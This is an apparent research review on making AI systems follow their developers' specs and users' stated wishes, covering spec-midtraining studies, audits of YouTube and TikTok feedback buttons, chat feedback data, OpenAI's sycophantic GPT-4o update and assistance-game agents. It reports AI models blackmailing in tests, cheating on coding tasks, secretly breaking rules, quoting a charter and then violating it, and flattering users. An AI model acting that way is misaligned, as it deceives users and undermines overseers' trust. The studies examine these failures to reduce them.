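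Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is a natural interpretation of the fall from 15% to 3%, but their instructions and rewrites could also have changed the tone, openness and details of the advice. A stricter test would keep each decision the same and replace its good explanation with a bad one of equal length. At least one of their methods probably works without reasons. They found that adding an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training reduced misalignment further. The instruction makes good behaviour less expected, so training pushes harder towards it, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting.

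Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. A large and varied collection reduced the blackmail rate in their tests from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't have to be about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material presented as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and uses chats mainly to learn how to apply it. They aren't sure what made the stories work, and think that any AI characters who were kind and ethical might have been enough.

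### Knowing a spec and acting on it

After training on these documents, a model gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model hadn't fully identified itself with Claude. The gap remained when they added chats with good answers in line with the constitution, and they found it even in the released model Claude Opus 4.5. This illustrates how a model can represent what its developers want without being guided by it, since it can learn an accurate description of a character called Claude and still treat some of it as information about somebody else.

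Despite the gap, the documents may have taught more than recitation. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions better and blackmailed less. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash and found a looser connection. Its early models could list the traits the documents described but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

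After many weeks of failed attempts, the team found that training on demonstration chats improved behaviour on all four of its alignment tests. Training on documents helped on most of them but often damaged the model's other abilities. The team's best source text explained how to trade the traits off against each other and when not to show them. The team suspects that too many examples of the form "if X, do Y" teach a model to do Y all the time. The chats could cause this problem too. One early set, meant to teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, produced a model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

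### OpenAI's contrary result

The strongest evidence against relying on such documents comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which tested documents from an earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The earlier study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added millions of machine-written texts in which an AI faces a choice and chooses well, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative. In multiple-choice tests, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching texts, it fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit persisted after further training turned the models into chatbots.

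OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' texts about well-behaved AIs, one on the same amount of text about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. It then trained all three to be reasoning models, including with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have obscured the effect of the documents.

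The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. That order did not hold on more realistic chat tests, one of which used real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception. The model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests, and each did better on one of those two. Both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents.

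On agentic tests, where the model could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, the three averages did not differ significantly. On both the chat and agentic tests, additional reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

OpenAI has no firm explanation for why training on documents about bad AIs helps. It suggests that either kind of document might make alignment failures more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training. If text about misbehaviour helps regardless of what it recommends, comparing models trained with and without the documents overstates the importance of their message. Anthropic's main blackmail results rest on such a comparison. The cheese experiment doesn't have this problem, because it compared two sets of documents with different messages.

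### Do the studies conflict?

The studies differ in what the documents described and in what came after them:

| Study | Subject of the documents | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs in general | General chat and preference training | Large on multiple-choice tests |
| OpenAI | AIs in general (same source) | Reasoning training without safety training | Clear on the same tests, none on average on agentic ones |
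| Li and colleagues | The model's own spec | Demonstrations of the spec | Large on agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and AIs in general | Ordinary chats, then in some runs reinforcement learning on avoiding harm | Large on blackmail tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's desired traits | General chats and demonstrations of the traits | Positive on most tests |

The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement. OpenAI used about eight times as much as Li and colleagues did, and roughly as much as Anthropic did in one of its largest experiments.

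The subject of the documents probably matters somewhat, because a spec describes what the model's own developers want and a story about an invented AI called Astra doesn't. But Anthropic also reduced misalignment with just 14 million tokens of stories about AIs in general, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

Later training seems more important. Li and colleagues followed the documents with demonstrations of the behaviour the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks rewarded avoiding harm, which pushes the model in the same direction. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems and gave the model no reason to keep what it had learned from the stories. Deliberative alignment also lost benefits after training for capabilities, which fits this explanation.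 Anthropic says it has used its methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and those models also train heavily on technical tasks. But it changed many other things at the same time, so we can't tell from their good results how much the documents contributed.

The two companies' results even agree on their most similar tests. OpenAI's chat tests included a lightly adapted blackmail scenario, which was the exception that favoured documents about good AIs. The model trained on those documents did better than the model trained on documents about bad AIs, and both did substantially better than the model trained on neither. If OpenAI had reported only that scenario, its study would have seemed to support Anthropic's. Anthropic's blackmail results may also be weaker evidence about other kinds of behaviour than the size of the improvement suggests.

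Findings differ on how widely the effects generalise. Anthropic found improvements on a broad automated assessment as well as on its blackmail tests, while OpenAI found no consistent effect beyond questions close to the documents. The method also seems sensitive to details. According to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, documents that confined misbehaviour to a marked context reduced misalignment in a model with 120 billion parameters, but the result did not carry over reliably to models in the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

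### What a few contrary examples can undo

Developers ran most of these tests on their own methods. OpenAI evaluated deliberative alignment, and Anthropic's researchers ran or supervised the work on Claude and on model spec midtraining. OpenAI's negative result, however, concerned another group's documents. Each company knows its own training process best, but it also chooses which experiments to run and publish. Baines and colleagues, who work outside these companies, provide the most useful check on the developers' findings.

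They tested the models that Li and colleagues had released and largely confirmed the main figures. With documents and demonstrations, misalignment was 3.3% in Qwen2.5 and 10.7% in Qwen3, compared with the reported 5% and 7%. With demonstrations alone, it was 47.9% and 14.0%. Adding the documents therefore reduced Qwen3's misalignment by only about 3 percentage points, less than originally reported.

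Baines and colleagues then built a test around an invented shipping business, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter. The charter considers factors such as a crew's skill and how recently it last had work, but never its price. They next trained the model on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When they later tested it on assignments where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

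They repeated this after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with assignments that chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still gave the charter's rules correctly and favoured following them over making a profit, about as often as before. The reverse test had a similar but weaker result. A model trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

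Bayes' rule partly explains this result. Both motives would produce the 8,028 unchanged examples, so those examples don't favour either one. Only the other 164 provide behavioural evidence about which motive is right. A learner that took the documents seriously as a statement of intent should still have considered that those 164, about 2% of the total, might be mistakes, but GLM-4.5-Air behaved more as if it trusted the examples over the documents.

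The documents did better in the agentic tests. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's demonstrations with ones that violated the spec. Misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the model with documents, but reached 65% in the model without them. When 20% of the demonstrations violated the spec, misalignment in the model with documents returned to 67%, its level before any of this training. Li and colleagues had reported much more resistance to contrary examples. However, their Qwen2.5 model in that experiment showed about 50% misalignment even without contrary examples, compared with 5% in their main results, so it had less room to get worse.

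Such documents are meant to make a model also follow the parts of a spec that nobody demonstrates. Baines and colleagues tested this by demonstrating five of the charter's clauses and covering two others only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. Many of the documents included worked examples of the two clauses, and the improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with plain descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models became less likely to follow the undemonstrated rules as they trained on demonstrations of the others.

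The type of later training mattered here too. In another Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when they were followed by supervised examples, but by only 8 when they were followed by reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. Most of these figures come from a single training run in a simple setting, and companies may have better methods than the public ones that Baines and colleagues used. Still, real training data probably contains some examples that contradict a developer's stated wishes. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their own methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

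## What deployed systems do with users' stated wishes

Users of commercial products often act against their own stated wishes. For example, someone might tell a video app to stop showing cooking clips, then watch the next one to the end. The app's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, can record both the request and the viewing. Chatbot companies have similar records because users complain about answers in words and also rate them with a click. Outsiders can't inspect how these products learn, but they can give a product a clear request and measure whether its output changes.

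### Telling YouTube to stop

YouTube users usually state their wishes by pressing a labelled button. They can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a recommended video, dislike a video, or delete it from their watch history. Two studies tested these controls in 2022 and reached nearly opposite conclusions about "Not interested".

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, studied real users for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned each person's button to send YouTube one of the four signals above or, for a placebo group, nothing. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part over nearly seven months, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs of a rejected video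 and a later recommendation. They called the recommendation bad if it resembled the rejected video.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 sock puppets, scripts that pose as users. Each watched 40 videos on a single topic, such as antitheism or the political right, and then applied one of YouTube's controls up to 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations before and after, on the homepage and beside a playing video.

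| Control | Real users: fewer bad recommendations than with the placebo | Sock puppets: fewer homepage recommendations on the topic than before |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% for recommended videos, 45% for watched ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

Beside a playing video, none of the controls had a significant effect on the sock puppets' recommendations.

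Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much feedback YouTube received. The volunteers who rejected anything rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects annoyed them, and could go on watching similar videos, which gave YouTube a reason to recommend more of them. A sock puppet could press "Not interested" dozens of times on one topic and watched nothing else. Mozilla also counted recommendations that appeared in the sidebar, or months after the rejection, while Liu, Wu and Resnick checked the homepage immediately. One of Mozilla's volunteers complained that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". Both results could therefore be right, since a single click may do little while many clicks on one topic may nearly clear that topic from the homepage, at least for a while.

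The percentages also measure very different things. Tubefilter (2022) reported the rates behind Mozilla's figures: 39% bad recommendations with the placebo and 22% with "Don't recommend channel". It described them as shares of participants, but under Mozilla's definition they are shares of video pairs. Mozilla had mostly selected pairs with a wide range of predicted risk, so 39% is not the share of bad videos in an ordinary feed. The 88% reduction comes from a small sample, in which the sock puppets that used "Not interested" went from about 57 unwanted recommendations in 200 to about 7 across the four topics.

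The two studies may rank the buttons differently because they define an unwanted video differently. Mozilla counted videos that closely resembled one the user had rejected. In its published example, a user rejects a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, and three months later still gets videos with nearly identical titles. If one channel makes all of these videos, blocking it solves the problem. Liu, Wu and Resnick counted videos on a broad topic that many channels cover. After their sock puppets used "Don't recommend channel", the rejected channels almost vanished, but other channels on the same topic still supplied between 16% and 24% of the homepage.

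Someone who presses "Not interested" might be rejecting the video, the channel or the subject, or might just not want to watch it that night. Mozilla acknowledges that one click need not suppress a topic forever, but counts any similar video afterwards as a failure. YouTube interprets the click more narrowly. In a reply to Mozilla quoted by 9to5Google, it said the controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. That policy is reasonable, though the sock puppet accounts came close to filtering out whole topics on the homepage.

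Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of those who use YouTube didn't know the "Not interested" option existed. Among people who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. A recommender that interprets a lack of feedback as satisfaction will therefore misjudge a large share of its users.

### Skipping, rejecting and watching again

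The newest audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested TikTok's phone app. The researchers trained an account to receive cooking videos, then copied its viewing history into new accounts so they could attribute later differences between the copies to what each one did next. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share of cooking videos shown to an account with no interest in cooking.

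Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 larger trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The accounts that used the button watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, so their behaviour contradicted their message. In 10 of the 15 trials, their feeds still had significantly less of the topic than the feeds of accounts that skipped the videos. TikTok evidently uses this explicit signal and gives it considerable weight. It also makes the button hard to find, since users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video.

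The effect often wore off once an account began watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, cooking returned in all five trials, fitness in four and sports betting in two. Topics returned less often for accounts that had used the button. A topic's return might suit someone whose tastes have changed, but it would be bad for someone trying to give up gambling who slips once.

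Positive feedback may affect recommendations less than people expect. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed data from real TikTok users and found that their recommendations changed little after they liked or shared a video.

### What outside audits can't establish

An audit compares what goes into a system with what comes out. A TikTok feed would look the same whether the recommender had learned that the account dislikes cooking or a separate filter had removed cooking videos from a finished list. Likewise, when a request has no effect, an outsider can't tell whether the platform discarded it, gave it little weight or interpreted it narrowly.

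Outsiders also don't know which videos the platform had available. Only 5% of homepage recommendations to the sock puppets that watched alt-right videos came from alt-right channels they hadn't already watched. Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that YouTube might have been suppressing such channels or might have had few left to recommend.

Sock puppet studies can't establish whether users were satisfied, because researchers choose the accounts' preferences. Kaplan and colleagues note that a control can have a measurable effect and still fall short of what its users expect. Mozilla's volunteers had real preferences, but people who install a tool for investigating YouTube are probably unhappier with the site than most users. Platforms also change their systems often, so neither YouTube study is good evidence about the site today.

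### Feeds that accept written requests

Users can specify in writing how broadly a preference applies, which a button leaves unclear. In February 2026, Meta introduced a feature on Threads that lets users post a request beginning with "Dear Algo", such as one for more posts about podcasts. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request adjusts the user's feed for three days. This suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television show, but someone who never wants to see diet advice again would have to repeat the request every three days. Each request must also be a public post. Meta's announcement gives no figures on how closely the feed follows these requests.

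Researchers have published more about how such a system can work. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether a person who made a particular request would approve of an item. They then trained smaller models to approximate those judgements, so that the system could respond to new requests immediately. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people reported more control and satisfaction and did not engage less with the recommendations. The sample is tiny, but the result is evidence against the idea that following users' requests must reduce engagement.

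The harder problem may be that people don't know what to ask for, so a system that follows their first request exactly may still disappoint them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. Some of them then answered questions from a language model, which suggested topics and borderline cases they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. In this group, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier one, and the rest were neutral. Others received similar guidance without an interviewer, and their preferences were split almost evenly between the two feeds.

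People also need to see what their request did. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) presents a Bluesky tool that combines written requests, reactions to individual posts and filters. The ten testers used broad controls to set a direction, reactions to refine the results and filters to remove things. Being able to check and correct the results mattered more to their experience than the number of controls.

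### The case for trusting behaviour

Platforms have a serious argument for relying on what people do. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices. The two often differ. A man may ask for documentaries because he likes to see himself as someone who watches them, and then watch football every night. If the recommender follows his request, he gets a feed he doesn't use. His viewing history also takes no effort for him to report, covers thousands of videos, and reflects changes in his tastes. The interviews about Bluesky feeds support part of this argument, because they show how incomplete a person's first description can be.

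However, clicks are also an unreliable guide to what people want. People watch things they later regret, and they can choose only from what the platform shows them. Suppose a man asks for no more betting videos and then watches the next one. He may have changed his mind, or he may find such videos hard to resist. If he would watch 80% of them in either case, then by Bayes' rule his viewing is not evidence for one explanation over the other, however much of it the platform records. But he is far more likely to repeat his request the next day if he is trying to stop than if he has changed his mind, so a repeated request is evidence that he finds the videos hard to resist.

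When what people say they want differs from what they click on, the difference therefore doesn't show which is wrong, but it is a reason to find out more, for example by asking people the next day whether they were glad they watched. Platforms also have a commercial reason to prefer clicks. According to PPC Land, the feed code that X released in January 2026 relies on predictions of engagement, such as clicks and replies. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults design news feeds for imagined people with stated values. The participants' comments suggest that engagement measures persist because they suit platforms' incentives, not because they reflect what users value. This is the participants' view, and the study did not examine how platforms make such decisions.

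### Complaints in chat logs

Chatbot users state their wishes more fully. A user who gets a chart without labels writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", so the developer can see what was missing from the first answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such remarks in two public collections of conversations. One comes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The other, WildChat, comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs.

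Researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They counted praise, rephrased requests, complaints, corrections and requests for missing information as feedback. By this broad definition, feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations, and little of it was praise. The true rate on Chatbot Arena is probably lower, because the Chatbot Arena conversations came from an earlier set in which every conversation contained some feedback.

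Detecting feedback automatically was difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4o mini whole conversations and examples of each type of feedback. It found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. The feedback itself could also mislead a learning system. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked the model for answering things it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some answers the model should not have given.

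To find out whether complaints help in training, the researchers collected 20,000 conversations of each kind they wanted to compare. GPT-4o mini wrote a new answer to each request that had led to a complaint, either from the request alone or with the old answer and the complaint in view. They then trained two small models on each set of new answers. These are the scores with WildChat data:

| Test and model | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with the complaint |
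|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna-7B | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench, Mistral-7B | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed. With Chatbot Arena data, the losses on WildBench were smaller and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Liu, Zhang and Choi concluded that researchers can learn a lot about users from such feedback, but that it is a noisy signal for training. They suggest that training a model to supply what earlier users left unsaid may make it follow precise instructions less closely.

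Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert errors. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts now deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the faulty answers, with and without a comment from a simulated user. They also tried this on 1,000 pieces of real feedback:

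| Model that revised the answers | Problem fixed without the comment | Problem fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

Even telling the model only that its answer was wrong helped somewhat. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions, it often missed the improvement and tended to favour stylistic changes. For inserted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed with the comment but not without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models are bad at recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves, and that this makes useful feedback look worthless.

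Their evidence is convincing for the inserted errors, where people's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem closely matched the model's. It is weaker for real conversations, where people and the model agreed only slightly better than chance. They also tested revisions and did not train a model on the feedback. WildBench also relies on a model to grade answers, so a biased judge could account for part of the losses there, but nobody has shown that it does.

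Another of their findings helps explain how a complaint can be useful and still be bad training data. A model classified only 48% of the real feedback as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the chatbot should give that user a vegan recipe. But a developer who trains on the corrected answer without the user's comment teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

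### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

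Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and began the release on April 24. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and started restoring the old version the next day. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

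The account describes an algorithmic failure and an organisational one. The algorithmic failure was that training rewarded approval, and a thumbs-up can mean that an answer was helpful or just flattering. The organisational failure was that people who had heard the testers' concerns decided to release the model anyway. A better training method would not have made them take the testers more seriously, and listening to the testers would have kept the model from the public without making it less sycophantic.

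The two failures reinforced each other because thumbs ratings were part of both the new reward signal and the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well on the test.

OpenAI's testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The clearest statement on sycophancy was in OpenAI's own Model Spec, which already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company did not measure the model against that section before release.

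OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to block launches over problems of this kind even when the A/B results look good. These changes address the organisational failure, but the algorithmic failure is harder to assess from outside because OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not publish how heavily it had weighted the thumbs ratings.

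## Tests of systems that learn through interaction and written feedback

Researchers who build their own system know exactly what went into it, while outsiders can only guess what a feed or a chatbot did with a complaint. Several groups have built systems meant to learn more from what people do and say. Some treat the person as a partner in a game, and others train a language model on written comments instead of scores. Both approaches have beaten standard methods in at least some tests. However, the games mostly involve people who don't speak, and most of the comments weren't written by people.

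### A building partner that nobody talks to

Assistance games long seemed too hard to solve outside toy problems. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one in the video game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it block by block. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but can't see the plan. The site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows about $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. Both players gain a point for each correct action and lose one for each mistake.

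Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when more reward follows them. Early guesses about an unseen house are usually wrong and lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the task was then no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain reward by stopping the person so that it can place the blocks itself.

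Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. It works like this:

1. The network takes in everything both players have done so far. It predicts which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which actions look promising for the assistant, and how many points the pair will still earn.
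2. A tree search imagines the assistant taking one of those actions, draws a likely human action from the network's prediction, and works out what the site would look like afterwards.
3. The search can't look up the reward, because that depends on the unseen house. It uses the average over all possible houses, weighted by the network's predictions.
4. The search repeats this many times, going deeper where the results look best. The assistant then favours the actions that the search explored most.
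5. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network to better predict the real houses, the person's actual moves, the points and the search's choices.

The average in the third step is

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

where θ is a possible house, *s* is the current state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\hat p(\theta \mid h')$ is the network's probability for that house once it has taken those actions into account. Suppose the network is 70% sure that a brick belongs in a certain spot. Placing one is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere or wait for the person's next move.

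Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with new houses. The "person" was a program trained to imitate recorded players:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The results were the same when the network chose alone during the test, without the search. The advantage therefore comes from what the network learned in training, not from extra computation in each game.

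An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating people. One simulation, which came close to the softmax assumption behind inverse reinforcement learning, was the worst at predicting what real players did. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Assistants trained with this model, or with another that only pursued reward, helped least. The best simulations combined imitation of recorded players with some planning.

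Sixteen real players then built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Players particularly liked how it handled corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

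The closest a player can come to complaining in this game is to break a block. The network's inputs are the blocks, the players' positions and inventories, and the time, so saying "two blocks lower" would have no effect. The method needed little human data, just 18 recorded games by five people. Its assumptions are harder to meet, because the developer needs a large collection of houses like the ones people will want and an exact way to score progress towards each. It is hard to see what the equivalents would be for a task like tidying a kitchen.

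### Questions without words and marks without reasons

Some earlier assistants also learned by watching a partner. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two programs together to collect objects on a small grid. One program, the principal, was told which of two kinds to collect, and the other, the assistant, had to work it out. When the principal lost points for moving, the assistant could identify the right kind from whether the principal took a single step, and then do all the collecting itself.

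In another version, each program saw only the squares next to it, and the assistant knew the right kind only half the time. When it didn't know, it moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then approached the object and took the last step towards it only if it was the right kind to collect. Nobody had programmed either behavior, but the assistant's move worked as a question and the principal's as an answer.

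Ten people then replaced the principal in a similar game about fruit. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a small but statistically reliable gain. The training used no human data, but it relied on people signalling much as the principal did. Woodward and colleagues noticed that each pair of programs had developed its own conventions. In one experiment both programs always opened with a move in the same direction, but the direction differed from one training run to the next. Programs from different runs were therefore less compatible, and a person, who has not trained with the assistant, is in a similar position.

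In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), people gave a DeepMind agent free-form language instructions in a simulated playroom, such as to put a tissue roll in the bath. The agent first learned by imitating human players. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments when the agent had made progress or gone wrong. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a score to these marks, comparing two moments in one recording instead of two answers to one prompt. The agent's reward for each step was the change in this score.

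To keep the reward model from ignoring the instruction, the researchers also added an artificial bad example for about a third of the recordings, either by swapping in an instruction from another recording or by giving the agent somebody else's reply. Only a model that related the words to the behaviour could recognise these examples as bad. In live play, people judged the final agent successful 89% of the time, which was a little over nine-tenths of the human rate and significantly higher than the rate for the agent trained only by imitation.

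The instructions had an effect, but the corrections were reduced to marks that didn't explain what was wrong. For example, a negative mark when the tissue roll hits the floor doesn't record whether the agent should have held it more tightly or never picked it up. The instructor during reinforcement learning was also a replay of an old recording that couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes. The work took a lot of human effort. Abramson and colleagues collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recorded play, not counting the raters' time.

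### Training on the comment instead of a score

Language models can take a written critique as input, so a developer doesn't have to reduce it to a score. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks training methods by how much of a critique they preserve, from preference scores at the bottom to methods that give the model the whole critique at the top.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, developed a method of the second kind, which they call a feedback-conditional policy. A model answers a question, and a critic comments on the answer. The developer then puts the comment *before* the question and trains the model to produce the answer that earned it:

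$$L = -\log \pi(o \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* the comment and *o* the answer. Once the model is in use, the prompt begins with a comment that the user would like to be able to make, such as "accurate and clear". The model then writes the kind of answer that tends to receive it. If training worked perfectly, the probabilities would follow Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, o)$$

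where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is how likely the critic is to make that comment about that answer.

Suppose the original chatbot, when asked to convert 30 °C to Fahrenheit, gives a rude correct answer 60% of the time, a polite wrong one 30% and a polite correct one 10%. The critic says "correct and polite" about 80% of the polite correct answers and, by mistake, about 2% of the others. Multiplying each answer's original probability by its chance of getting that comment, then rescaling, gives the polite correct answer a probability of 0.08/0.098, or 82%, when "correct and polite" is in the prompt. A rude answer that earned "correct but rude" is also useful training data. Training on it makes rudeness more likely after a comment that mentions rudeness, whereas training on a preference comparison that the rude answer won would make the model ruder in general.

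In a second stage, the model answers new questions with a desirable comment in the prompt, and the critic comments on each answer. Training pairs each answer with the critic's comment instead of the one in the prompt. If the prompt said "correct and polite" but the answer was correct and rude, it goes into the training data as "correct but rude".

Luo and colleagues compared the method with training on scores from the same critic, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B:

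| Training | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Only the correct answers | 30.4% |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8% |
| Scores, with reinforcement learning | 38.4% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% |

The last two rows are tied. That is a respectable result, because a maths answer is right or wrong, so a score captures nearly everything that matters about it and the extra information in comments could help little on this test. Changing the comment in the prompt gives better evidence that the model uses the words. After the first stage, accuracy on one maths test was 68.5% with a favourable comment and 17.1% with a damning one. A comment criticising unnecessary code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

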